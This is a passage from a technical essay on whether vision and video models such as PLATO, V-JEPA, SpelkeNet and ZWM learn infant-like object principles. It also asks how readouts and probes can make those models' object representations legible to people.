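The sum runs over all the slots, so the weights for any one location add up to 1, and a slot can gain a larger share of a location only if other slots lose some of theirs. The network then updates each slot using an average of the locations, weighted by the slot's share of each, and repeats the cycle a few times. If one slot starts out slightly more similar to a red ball than the others are, it gets most of the ball's locations in the first round, comes to resemble the ball more closely, and gets nearly all of them in the next. During training the network has to redraw the image from the slots alone, which rewards it for dividing the image into parts that are easy to describe separately.

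An extension called SAVi handles video by carrying the slots forward from frame to frame and correcting them as it goes, according to *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (2026).

Each of Spelke's principles has a fairly natural counterpart in a network of this kind, though none of the matches is exact.

| Principle | Design choice | What the design still allows |
|---|---|---|
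| Cohesion | One slot for each connected region | Slot Attention never checks that a slot's locations touch, so one slot could take two similar balls |
| Continuity | The same slot follows an object over time | The position stored in the slot can still jump, and two slots can claim the same place |
| Contact | Slots affect one another only rarely, when their objects are close | Being close is not the same as touching |

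### PLATO

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to test whether such a design helps. It describes PLATO, a model from the AI company DeepMind. PLATO divides each video frame into objects and compresses each object into a code of 16 numbers. A second network then predicts each object's next code from its past codes and its interactions with the other objects.

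Piloto and colleagues compared PLATO with "flat" models, which used a single code for the whole scene. The larger flat model's code had 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight object codes combined, and its predictor had about four million more adjustable parameters than PLATO's. All the models trained on the same simulated videos of things rolling, falling and colliding.

The test used violation of expectation, with a model's prediction error in place of looking time. Each of five concepts had 5,000 sets of two possible and two impossible videos. The researchers made the impossible videos by splicing together pieces of the possible ones, so that every frame, and every pair of neighbouring frames, appeared in both kinds. A model passed a set if its total error was larger for the impossible videos.

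| Concept | PLATO | Larger flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia (no unexplained turns) | 73% | 69% |
| Object persistence | 68% | 51% |
| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Unchangeableness (a hidden object keeps its features) | 66% | 49% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the flat model learned next to nothing about three of the concepts. PLATO also did well on videos it had never trained on, from another laboratory, including versions of the rotating screen from the 1985 infant study, where it scored 79 and 97 per cent. It needed only about 28 hours of video to show clear effects.

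However, the simulator's data identified the pixels belonging to each object and matched each object from one frame to the next. PLATO was therefore given most of the cohesion principle and the part of continuity that concerns identity, and had to learn only how objects behave. Without training on the dynamics it showed no effects, so this information was not enough by itself.

The advantage over the flat models may also depend on how much the test events differ from the training data. In preliminary work, Piloto and colleagues trained both kinds of model on events much more like the test events, and the gap between the models shrank considerably. If that holds more generally, building in objects would improve prediction less for a developer with a vast collection of videos, and the remaining reason to do it would be legibility.

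PLATO is only partly legible. A person can tell which code describes the ball, because the designers gave each object its own code, but nothing fixes what the 16 numbers in that code mean. To find the ball's position, a person would still have to work out how the code stores it.

### AXIOM and the problem of real scenes

*AXIOM* (2025) goes further by fixing what some of the numbers mean. It is a game-playing system that learns without the gradient descent used for neural networks. It treats every pixel as a point with a colour and a position, and models the pixels as a mixture of slots, each covering a blob with a certain centre, colour, width and height. The designers specify which entries in a slot give position and which give colour, and training does not change this. Anyone can therefore read an object's position directly from its slot.

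For motion, AXIOM learns a shared library of simple patterns, such as falling, sliding and bouncing. Each pattern *l* is a linear rule that gives an object's next state from its present one:

*x*<sub>t</sub> = *D*<sub>l</sub>*x*<sub>t−1</sub> + *b*<sub>l</sub> + noise

Another component selects which pattern applies to an object, based on factors such as the object's type, the player's action, and the identity and distance of the nearest other object. A ball might follow the "free flight" pattern until it gets near a paddle, then switch to "bounce". If no existing pattern or slot explains what happens, AXIOM adds a new one, and it periodically merges those it does not need.

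AXIOM learned ten simple games within 10,000 steps each and outperformed standard deep-learning agents given the same amount of play. The standard version of AXIOM learns the distance at which objects begin to interact, while in one variant the designers set it. With the right distance, this variant scored higher on most of the games, but the designers had to find that distance separately for each game. Building in the contact principle therefore seems to help, provided that the designers know what counts as contact in the world the system will face.

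The main objection to this approach is that it has trouble with real scenes. AXIOM's designers chose games made of single-coloured shapes to avoid having to find objects in complicated images. PLATO avoided the same problem by getting its objects from a simulator. A photograph of a kitchen contains shiny, overlapping and partly hidden things, and a blob of one colour describes most of them poorly. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, add that Slot Attention is harder to scale up and train because it is a separate module added to a transformer. They also cite slot models that work on real-world images, so the difficulty with real scenes is not absolute.

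Their own reply is that large networks may not need slots, because they learn which parts of an image belong together anyway.

### Which patches belong together

A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Psychologists call the grouping of an object's features into one whole "binding", and some have doubted that transformers can do it. Li and colleagues tested this by taking the numbers *x* and *y* that a trained network computes for two patches, and fitting a small classifier, or probe, to predict whether the patches belong to the same object:

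P(same object) = σ(*x*<sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>2</sub>*y* + *b*)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training the probe sets the two matrices *W* and the constant *b* but leaves the vision network unchanged.

With DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, the probe was right for 90.2 per cent of pairs. Always answering "different" would score 72.6 per cent, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. The result depended on what the network was trained to do, and MAE, a network that learns by filling in missing pixels, reached only 76.3 per cent. The signal in DINOv2 helped to separate two cars of the same make and model, so it recorded more than the kind of thing each patch showed. When Li and colleagues removed the signal from DINOv2's internal activity, the network did worse at other tasks, which suggests that it uses the signal.

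These results best support the hope that the units might arise unaided. However, these networks learned to group patches from still images, whereas four-month-olds see the two ends of a partly hidden rod as one object only when the rod moves.

But the signal concerns pairs of patches. Li and colleagues found that a probe that compared patches directly did better than one that first assigned each patch to an object and then compared the assignments. To find the ball in such a network, a person would have to test many pairs and group the patches that belong together, which is more work than reading a slot.

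The groups may also not be quite right. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) found that the probe is steadily less likely to bind two patches of one object as the distance between them grows, until the probability levels off above zero. Binding was weaker for large objects, and less reliable at separating two objects of the same kind than two of different kinds. Partial hiding made no difference once Singal controlled for object size. Under the cohesion principle, distance should not matter as long as a connected surface joins the two points. An infant who has seen a long table move treats its two ends as parts of one object, but the probe might put them in different groups.

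A still image cannot show whether a network keeps track of a hidden object, so researchers have turned to models that predict video.

### V-JEPA and the measurement of surprise

V-JEPA, from Meta, is the best-known example of a video model that seems to learn about objects without help. Developers train it by hiding parts of videos and having it predict what is missing. One network, the encoder, turns video into an abstract representation, and another, the predictor, predicts the encoder's representation of the missing part rather than its pixels. This lets the model ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves.

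In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido and colleagues (2025) gave V-JEPA pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. The model saw the beginning of each and predicted the rest, and they measured its "surprise" as the distance between the prediction and the encoding of what actually followed:

surprise = ‖ predictor(encoder(past)) − encoder(future) ‖

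V-JEPA counted as correct on a pair of videos if its surprise was greater for the impossible one. It was correct for 98 per cent of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel. A model that predicts pixels and two that answer in text did little better than untrained networks.

Accuracy varied a good deal by principle. Smaller versions of V-JEPA scored about 86 per cent on both permanence and continuity in IntPhys, compared with 51 per cent for untrained networks. They did not reliably outperform untrained networks on solidity or collisions in the other benchmarks that tested those principles. At about five months, infants seem to expect solid objects to block one another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA's training may have included too few interactions between objects, or that the model may process too few frames per second to capture them.

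A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video, repeated many times, scored above 70 per cent on every IntPhys property. The videos were online tutorials, which presumably contain many cuts, so editing doesn't prevent a network from learning some continuity, at least over the three or four seconds that V-JEPA processes at a time.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can understand intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. This is reasonable for permanence and continuity in simple scenes, although the size of the effect depends on how it is measured. For each property, they used whichever amount of preceding video gave the best result. When *Time-JEPA* (2026) tested the original V-JEPA on GRASP with a single fixed setting, the model scored 50.7 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

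The implications of V-JEPA's success for legibility are much less clear. Garrido and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the model captures how objects behave "without the need to represent them directly". If the hypothesis is correct, V-JEPA predicts that a hidden ball will reappear, as an infant does, but the model has no particular variable for the ball.

### IntPhys 2: from chance to 93 per cent in a year

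The high scores on IntPhys led Meta researchers to build a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,416 videos show realistic scenes with shadows, varied backgrounds and sometimes a moving camera, and in each one something is out of view at some point. The videos test permanence, continuity, solidity and "immutability", the principle that objects keep their shape and structure.

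The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should hit it and change course. Otherwise, it should roll straight on. Swapping the two outcomes produces the two impossible videos, so a model cannot succeed by treating the brick alone, or a certain movement alone, as a sign that a video is impossible.

The models of 2025 did badly. The scores below are percentages, and 50 is what guessing would give.

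| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos-4B (video model) | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (answers in text) | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | – | 96.4 |

Bordes and colleagues even reported each model's best run out of about a dozen. Results again depend on the set-up, since *Back to the Features* (2025) reports that Cosmos scored 98 to 100 per cent on the three parts of the original benchmark. Bordes and colleagues list no human score for that benchmark, but Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA did at least as well as people on every property in it.

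By June 2026, AI could detect these violations. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) report a score of 93.3 per cent on the benchmark. They ran networks that encode single images on each video, one frame at a time, and measured five geometric properties of the resulting series of encodings. The comparison with people's 96 per cent is rough, because the two papers may not score videos in exactly the same way.

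The method illustrates how a system can detect an anomaly without making it legible to a person. When a ball vanishes, the series of encodings presumably bends in an unusual way, and a measure of bending can detect this even if nothing represents the ball. A person can use the measure to identify a suspicious video, but would need something else to find out which object vanished and where it had been.

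Probes of video models raise a similar problem. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) trained probes on a model's internal activity to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos, and the best was right 70.1 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell close to chance when the researchers removed two or three directions from that activity, so most of the information lay along them. The signal is compact enough for people to find and read, but it shows only that something is wrong, without identifying the object involved.

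Results on IntPhys 2 also depend on how powerful the probe is. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), every model scored between about 55 and 68 per cent. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) compared several probes on V-JEPA 2, and the score rose from 41 with a simple linear probe to 78 with one that could compare different moments in the video. Either the model contains more information than simple probes can extract, or the stronger probe learned to do part of the task itself. Both possibilities are a problem for anyone trying to read the model, and the scores don't show which is correct.

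### When the impossible event is less surprising

Bogartz and colleagues argued that infants' looking times might reflect familiarity more than knowledge of objects. The same doubt applies to V-JEPA's prediction error, but researchers can test it far more thoroughly there because they can run the model on thousands of videos, while infants soon lose interest.

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) showed simulated videos of a falling ball to V-JEPA 2. The ball had either a solid platform or an opening beneath it, and it either stopped at that height or kept falling.

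| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The average error varied with the type of motion and was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not it had anything to rest on. With the platform in place, the error was therefore lower when the ball passed through the platform than when it landed. Someone who had tested only the opening would have concluded that V-JEPA 2 had learned that objects need support.

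They then used separate videos to set a threshold for flagging impossible events. It wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed normally on the platform. In other tests with V-JEPA models, repeating a single frame often gave a higher error than the original moving video, and changing the colours throughout a video lowered the error. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a small world model's error rises when objects teleport, but Hristov and colleagues found that colour changes alone also raise it.

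V-JEPA 2 may still have information about objects, since a linear probe could separate possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos 58 per cent of the time, a little better than chance. But the results above show that prediction error is a poor way to find out what the model represents. IntPhys 2 guards against this mistake with its sets of four, and the PLATO test did something similar by splicing.

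More direct tests measure what a model retains about an object while it is hidden. *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* tries to recover the direction of an object that is no longer in view, on the grounds that judging whether a video is plausible doesn't measure persistence directly. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) removes the region around a hidden object from a video model's input, has the model fill in the gap, and compares the result with the encodings of two scenes that are identical except within that region. If the filled-in part reliably matched the scene that contains the object, the model would be storing something about the object where the object should be. Researchers have also extracted the outlines of objects from general video predictors, including SpelkeNet and the model in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*,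 which the next section covers.

### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models take images or video together with text and answer in ordinary language. Anyone can ask them what happened to the ball, but this doesn't by itself solve the translation problem, because their answers need not depend on anything they have represented about the ball.

In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 112 vision language models on conservation, Piaget's term for understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. For example, someone spreads out a row of coins or pours water into a taller glass, and the model has to say whether the amounts are still equal. Each of the 192 videos has a partner in which the quantity does change. Each question had three possible answers, and models' average scores ranged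 from about 20 to 69 per cent, while people scored 98 per cent.

Most models tended to answer "the same" whatever they saw, so those that did well when the quantity stayed the same usually did badly when it changed. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision got both videos of a pair right more than a third of the time. Luo and colleagues treat a third as chance, though a model that guessed would get both right only one time in nine. Most models did worse than guessing, since 82 of them got fewer than a tenth of the pairs right.

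The most revealing experiment replaced the pictures with blank white images. On questions where the correct answer was "the same", models gave that answer 85.7 per cent of the time with blank images, compared with about 60 per cent when they could see the events. The text of the question was apparently enough to suggest the answer, so the models' fluent replies were a poor guide to what they had represented.

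Conservation is not one of the object principles, and children master it years after infancy. Pouring water involves a substance, and the principles don't fit substances well. Similar models have done poorly on the principles themselves. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) reports that the largest open models scored about 52 per cent on IntPhys 2.

All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. *PhyGround* (2026) gives more recent examples, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro rated computer-generated videos from 1 to 5. The model gave the lowest score to a collision between two steel balls that people found realistic, and the highest to a falling frisbee that people found clearly wrong. These are selected mistakes, so they show that errors still happened in 2026 but not how often.

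### Training a video model on hidden objects

If a network doesn't learn the principles from ordinary video, developers can train it on many examples that depend on them. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (September 2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues released a collection of such examples called WROP. Its 150 small programs each produce endless variations on one animated scene. Ninety of the programs concern permanence and sixty concern solidity, and several copy Baillargeon's infant experiments.

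A video model gets the first half of each five-second scene and a text description, and has to generate the second half, in which the important event happens. In one scene, a ball sits under the front one of three identical cups on a turntable, which then turns by 180 degrees. The model has to show the cup now at the back being lifted. In another, a ball rolls towards a panel with a hole half as wide as the ball, and should stop there.

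Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, Cosmos3-Nano, on 1.5 million of these scenes to make PWM-WROP, then compared it with 13 other video models. Twenty people watched pairs of continuations without knowing which model had made each, and picked the better one or called it a tie. The researchers used these 361 judgments to calculate chess-style ratings, with an average of 1,500.

| Model | Type | Rating |
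|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | Regenerates the scene | 1,724 |
| MiniMax H3 | Regenerates the scene | 1,724 |
| PWM-WROP | Continues the video | 1,680 |
| Seedance 2.5 | Regenerates the scene | 1,650 |
| Grok Imagine | Continues the video | 1,457 |
| MAGI-1 24B | Continues the video | 1,248 |

PWM-WROP came third overall and first among the four models that continue a video from its last frame. Its lead over Grok Imagine, the next best of the four, implies that people would be expected to prefer PWM-WROP to Grok Imagine a little under 80% of the time. It ranked this high even though its videos had a much lower resolution than the others.

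The comparison does not show how much the fine-tuning helped. The 14 models did not include Cosmos3-Nano before fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that architectural differences could explain part of the gap. PWM-WROP had also trained on scenes from the same 150 programs that produced the test, though not on the same videos, so it may have learned these kinds of scene more than any general principle. People also judged naturalness and agreement with the description, not just permanence and solidity.

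PWM-WROP ranked first when a screen passed in front of several stationary objects, and third both for objects that moved behind something and for objects in containers. It ranked second when an object lost its support, fifth when a barrier should have blocked an object, and eighth for collisions. V-JEPA also did poorly on solidity and collisions, although its developers trained it quite differently. These results suggest that contact is harder to learn from video than persistence, but the evidence is weak because each of WROP's rankings rests on fewer than a hundred comparisons.

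The other models' mistakes are easy to recognise. Seedance 2.5 rotated the turntable correctly but then revealed the ball under whichever cup was now at the front. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 changed three balls in a tunnel into four. A model with a slot for each ball would be less likely to add a ball, because an extra ball would need an extra slot.

Fine-tuning may have improved PWM-WROP's behaviour, but it did not change the model's architecture, which has no separate part for representing a ball hidden under a cup. The model may have formed a variable for the ball's position during training, but Zhang and colleagues did not look for one. Their collection would make such a search easier, because it records where every object is in every frame, even when the object is hidden. A researcher could train a probe to predict these positions from the model's internal activity and check whether fine-tuning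 made them easier to recover.

### Learning simple concepts first

WROP changes what a network learns from, but developers could also change the order in which it learns. Treger and Ullman (2025) did this with the concept of an animate thing in *From Infants to AI*. Infants expect a person who has reached for a toy to go after the same toy when it moves, but they don't expect this of an inanimate object. Treger and Ullman turned this into a prediction task, in which a girl who had gone to a cake on the left would follow the cake when it moved to the right, whereas a suitcase would go left again.

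Two networks were alike except that one received an extra label indicating whether the actor was animate. The label was arbitrary, and the network was given no information about what it implied. With 320 training examples, the network with the label reached 100 per cent accuracy, while the other reached about 80 per cent. In a harder version with actors new to both networks, the network with the label again scored 100 per cent and the other scored 65 per cent.

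In these experiments, people supplied the answer to the hardest part of the problem. A third experiment removed this advantage. At the start of each sequence, the actor either moved by itself or stayed still, one of the cues infants use to recognise living things. One network first learned to classify actors by this cue, which took 320 examples, and then used its classification to learn the prediction task. The other, which had to learn everything at once, performed at chance with 1,280 examples and reached only 88 per cent with the largest set, while the network that had learned in stages was nearly perfect.

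Treger and Ullman used tiny tasks, designed so that animacy determined the answer. Animacy affects when infants expect contact, but it is not one of the object principles. The experiments therefore give more support to learning in stages than to starting with Spelke's principles in particular.

Even so, the method has an advantage for legibility that WROP lacks. The network that learned in stages passes an explicit "animate" label from one stage to the next, so a person can read the label and change it to see whether the prediction changes. Developers could do the same with objects by first training a network to find and follow bounded things, then letting it make predictions only from what it has found. PLATO works much like this, except that a simulator found the objects. But in any such design, the later stages might need information that the labels leave out. If developers let the network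 pass on extra numbers to make up for this, training could put the important information in those numbers, which nobody would know how to read.

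## Reading objects out of a trained world model

A network without slots has no designated place where people can look up an object. To find out what objects it represents, they need a readout, a procedure that extracts a quantity such as an object's outline from the trained model. One kind is a probe like those in the previous section, which people train on labelled examples. Another kind needs no labels. It slightly changes the model's input and measures how the prediction changes. If a video model predicts that the handle, rim and base of a mug will all move when someone pushes the handle, the mug moves as one object in its predictions, whatever variables the model uses internally.

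### Poking a photograph

Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, used imaginary pushes to find objects in still photographs. Their model, SpelkeNet, is a transformer with seven billion parameters that takes a picture and predicts optical flow, which is how far and in which direction each point will move in the next moment. It learned from about 7,000 hours of video, much of it from the internet. Nobody labelled the objects in these videos, but another network, trained on known motions, calculated the flow that SpelkeNet learned to predict.

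The procedure for finding an object has five steps:

1. Choose a point that is likely to move. SpelkeNet gives a probability for every possible movement of each point, so the researchers add up the probabilities of all movements above a certain size. The total is high for a cup and low for a wall or the sky.
2. Apply a virtual poke, by adding to the input that this point moves in a certain direction. The researchers also specify that the camera stays still, because otherwise the model might treat the poke as camera movement and shift the whole scene.
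3. Have the model predict the motion of every other point.
4. Repeat this for pokes in eight directions, with three predictions for each.
5. Group the points that move with the poke.

For the last step, let *f*<sub>r</sub> be the movement in poke *r*, and let *E*<sub>r</sub>(*u*) be the average movement the model predicts at point *u* in response. With *R* pokes, the score of point *u* is

score(*u*) = (1/*R*) Σ<sub>r</sub> *f*<sub>r</sub> · *E*<sub>r</sub>(*u*)

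Suppose the researchers poke a mug ten pixels to the right, then left, up and down. Each time, the rest of the mug moves ten pixels the same way, so every point on it scores 100. The model also predicts that a sleeve in the background will drift five pixels to the right whatever happens to the mug. The sleeve scores 50 for the first poke, −50 for the second and 0 for the other two, so its average is zero. An automatic threshold picks out the high-scoring region as the object.

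SpelkeNet makes several predictions per poke because a poke can have more than one plausible result. When someone pulls a person's hand, the hand may move alone or the whole person may move with it. A model that makes a single prediction has to average the two outcomes, which blurs both the hand and the person.

Poking also helps separate objects that touch. The object principles alone could not separate the SmartVault's diamond from its pedestal until something moved it, but a virtual poke can supply the movement. When the researchers poked the bottom object in a stack, SpelkeNet's outline included everything resting on it. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) goes further and estimates, for each pair of objects, how likely the second is to move if someone pokes the first. If poking the pedestal moves the diamond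 but poking the diamond doesn't move the pedestal, a person can conclude that they are separate objects and that the pedestal supports the diamond.

SpelkeNet outlines objects in still pictures, which young infants apparently can't do. Four-month-olds needed motion to see the partly hidden rod as one object. SpelkeNet has presumably learned what movable things tend to look like, so its outlines reflect a good deal of experience as well as the principle that objects hold together.

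### How people chose the test images

To test SpelkeNet, Venkatesh and colleagues built a benchmark called SpelkeBench. They started from EntitySeg, a collection of internet photographs in which people had already outlined the contents. They removed the outlines of background regions such as sky and ground, then removed by hand the outlines of things that don't normally move, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. From the results, they selected 500 varied images whose remaining outlines all fitted Spelke's definition. They also drew outlines on about 50 images from robotics recordings.

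In the main test, a method is given the location of one point on an object and must return the object's outline. The result is usually scored by overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines divided by the total area they cover together. An outline that covers half of an object and nothing else scores 0.5. The last column below shows the share of objects each method found, averaged over stricter and looser standards for counting an object as found.

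| Method | Average overlap | Share of objects found |
|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| SAM2, trained on a large collection of outlines | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| DINO, best of three versions | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| CWM, an earlier model that makes one prediction per poke | 0.48 | 0.33 |

SAM2 often outlined regions that stand out visually but do not move on their own, such as a printed logo or a patch of skin. DINO tended to merge neighbouring objects of the same kind. SpelkeNet's lead over SAM2 is modest but unlikely to be chance, since the 2026 paper reports the same score for SpelkeNet's successor, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.08 for its lead. A slot model in the same comparison scored only 0.25, but it had trained on much simpler images, so its score is stronger evidence that slots are hard to get working on photographs than that they are flawed in principle.

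When each method had to find every object without being given a point, SpelkeNet's overlap fell to 0.57, below SAM2's 0.68. SAM2 reached that score by proposing many outlines, only about 11 per cent of which matched an object, compared with 35 per cent for SpelkeNet. The benchmark exaggerates this difference somewhat, because it counts an accurate outline of a wall as a mistake.

The selection of images also means that a high score shows only that a method agrees with people about which things can move, in scenes where people find the question easy. Agreement with people is what matters for legibility, but the benchmark leaves out sand, spills and other cases that the object principles handle badly. It also cannot show whether the model has additional ways of grouping the world that no person would use.

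### Learning from children's head cameras

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, by Aw, Kotar and colleagues, applies the same idea to a model trained on what children see. The Zero-shot World Model, or ZWM, takes two video frames 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. It receives the whole first frame but only 10 per cent of the second, about 100 of 1,024 small square patches, and predicts the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the patches from the second mainly provide information about how things have moved. Someone can therefore shift a single patch to see what the model predicts would happen if an object moved.

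Aw and colleagues write every readout as three operations on the trained predictor Ψ and its input *x*:

*x*<sub>δ</sub> = perturb(*x*)

δΨ = compare(Ψ(*x*), Ψ(*x*<sub>δ</sub>))

output = aggregate(δΨ)

In the simplest readout, the researchers perturb the first frame by painting a white dot on it, then compare the model's predictions of the second frame with and without the dot. The marked point has moved to wherever the two predictions differ most. Applying this readout to pictures from a left and a right camera gives relative depth, because nearer things shift more between the two views. To outline an object, the researchers shift a patch of it by 25 to 35 pixels, fix the corners of the image to indicate a still camera, and measure which other parts move. They do this in eight directions and combine the results.

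The videos come from BabyView, a collection of 868 hours, or roughly three months of waking life, recorded by head-mounted cameras on 34 children aged about five months to five years. One version of ZWM trained on only 132 hours from a single child aged between 9 and 30 months, and did about as well on most tasks.

On SpelkeBench, the larger of two models trained on BabyView reached an average overlap of 0.50, about the same as the best version of Mask2Former, a network trained on outlines drawn by people, and below SAM2's 0.62. The same model trained on the 7,000 hours of more varied video reached 0.61. The children's recordings were therefore enough for the model to learn to produce fairly good outlines, though not the best ones.

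Aw and colleagues also made a physics benchmark of 100 pairs of frames in which a hand moves one or two objects on a table. The model gets the first frame, the hand's new position and some fixed background, and predicts the rest of the second frame. Three of the five categories test Spelke's principles directly. A pushed object should move as a whole (cohesion), an object should move when another hits it (action on contact), and an object some distance away should stay put (no action at a distance). The other two categories concern objects that support one another.

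The larger BabyView model was correct 95 per cent of the time, but the criterion is generous, since a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than to the first. A finer score runs from 0, for predicting no change, to 1, for predicting the movement exactly. The model scored 0.93 for cohesion, 0.89 for action on contact and 0.90 for no action at a distance, but only 0.79 and 0.74 for the two kinds of support. These scores are better than expected from the poor contact results in the previous section, although this test covers only a moment and gives the model the hand's position.

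### Two training objectives and two readouts

A good outline might reflect what the model has learned or how cleverly people designed the readout. To separate the two, Aw and colleagues trained the smaller BabyView model in different ways, keeping the network and the videos the same, and applied two readouts to each version.

The standard training objective shows the model all of the first frame and 10 per cent of the second. The main alternative shows it 10 per cent of each frame. Another shows it 55 per cent of each, which is the same total as the standard objective but split evenly between the frames.

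The first readout is the perturbation method described above. The second compares the network's internal descriptions of different patches, without any perturbation. To outline an object, it starts from one patch and adds connected patches whose descriptions are similar enough. Neither readout trains on labels. However, the researchers tried the similarity readout on many layers, and at many thresholds for outlines, and kept its best benchmark result, so the comparison does not unfairly disadvantage it.

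| What training reveals | Readout | Motion: points placed correctly | Depth: pairs ordered correctly | Outlines: average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of frame 1, 10% of frame 2 | Perturbation | 62% | 94% | 0.496 |
| All of frame 1, 10% of frame 2 | Similarity | 53% | 87% | 0.417 |
| 10% of both | Perturbation | 54% | 72% | 0.479 |
| 10% of both | Similarity | 34% | 70% | 0.379 |
| 55% of both | Perturbation | 48% | 74% | 0.213 |
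| 55% of both | Similarity | 13% | 54% | 0.163 |

The standard objective combined with the perturbation readout gave the best result on all three tasks, and weakening either one made every result worse. Which one matters more depends on the task and the replacement objective. For outlines, switching to the similarity readout worsened the result by 0.079. Switching to the objective that reveals 10 per cent of both frames worsened it by only 0.017, but switching to the one that reveals 55 per cent of both worsened it by 0.283. For depth, switching to either of these objectives did more damage than switching the readout.

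Aw and colleagues attribute the results to how each objective distributes information about motion. If the model must work out what has moved from only a few patches, each patch comes to strongly influence the prediction, so a person can control the prediction by shifting a patch. If both frames reveal half their patches, shifting one has little effect because the others are inconsistent with the shift.

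They tested part of this explanation by revealing more and more of the second frame and measuring the error on patches they never revealed. Revealing ten of the 1,024 patches removed 65 per cent of the error with the standard objective and 55 per cent with the objective that shows 10 per cent of both frames. The difference is in the expected direction, but it isn't large.

According to the paper's main text, the model trained on 55 per cent of both frames also has internal representations whose similarities to one another resemble those in the standard model, and only the perturbation readout fails on it. The paper's figures contradict this. On motion, the similarity readout fell from 53 to 13 per cent, while the perturbation readout fell only from 62 to 48 per cent. The supplement instead concludes that this objective produces a worse representation, which fits the figures better. The experiment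 therefore does not show that a model can represent objects as well as the standard model does and only be harder to read.

Other figures in the paper come closer to showing this. They compare models of the same size trained on different videos, and which model outlines objects better depends on which of the two readouts is used.

| Model and training video | Perturbation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
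| Smaller model, 868 hours from children | 0.496 | 0.417 |
| Smaller model, 7,000 varied hours | 0.522 | 0.383 |
| Larger model, 868 hours from children | 0.500 | 0.414 |
| Larger model, 7,000 varied hours | 0.610 | 0.385 |

The perturbation readout shows that the extra video made both models better at representing objects, the larger one by a good deal, even though both scored slightly worse on the similarity readout. A poor result from one readout is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent objects. Similarly, V-JEPA 2 was correct on 96 per cent of the physics benchmark but scored only 0.25 for outlines with the similarity readout. Aw and colleagues point out that a model with low scores like this may still have learned something useful that people lack a way to extract.

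This bears on the fourth premise, that a model is easier to translate into human concepts if it uses the same units as people. ZWM has no slots, and its designers never specified what an object is, yet people can extract object outlines from it because the designers chose a training objective that suits the extraction method. Developers may therefore be able to make a world model partly legible by choosing the objective and the readout together, without dividing the network into objects.

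### What is fixed and what is learned

Aw and colleagues describe their model as a form of "architectural nativism". Only the network's architecture, learning rule and readouts are fixed from the start, and everything it knows about particular scenes comes from experience. They suggest that in children the readouts might be circuits wired in by evolution. They present their results as a challenge to stronger nativist views, which hold that infants start with concepts of objects.

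The model shows that a learner can get object outlines from a child's visual experience without built-in object representations. But the readout that finds the outlines assumes that whatever moves together is one object, which is close to Spelke's principle of cohesion. A nativist could reply that the principle is still innate, but is built into the readout instead of the network.

The model is less informative about when infants learn. Its ability to outline objects developed most slowly, taking about 70 per cent of the training run, or some 66 days of waking experience, to make most of its improvement. Four-month-old infants have had more experience than that. However, the recordings come mostly from older children, who can sit up, crawl and handle things, so they may contain more useful information about objects than a younger infant gets.

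### What the readouts leave out

The readouts work only on things that are in view. ZWM predicts one frame from another a fraction of a second earlier, so it cannot remember a ball that rolled behind a sofa some time ago, and there is no visible patch of the ball to shift. Aw and colleagues left object permanence out of their physics benchmark because it mainly tests memory, and a model that had learned the physics might still fail by forgetting the object. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it means nobody has used these readouts to recover a hidden object's position. That is the kind of latent variable people most need help with, since they can already see the outline of a mug in view.

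ZWM also makes a single prediction, which is blurry when several outcomes are possible. It has no words or kinds, so someone can point at a patch and get the outline of whatever it belongs to, but can't ask where the diamond is or whether this is a diamond. The readout starts from the camera's picture, so it might fail if someone fakes the picture. The section on eliciting latent knowledge discusses this problem.

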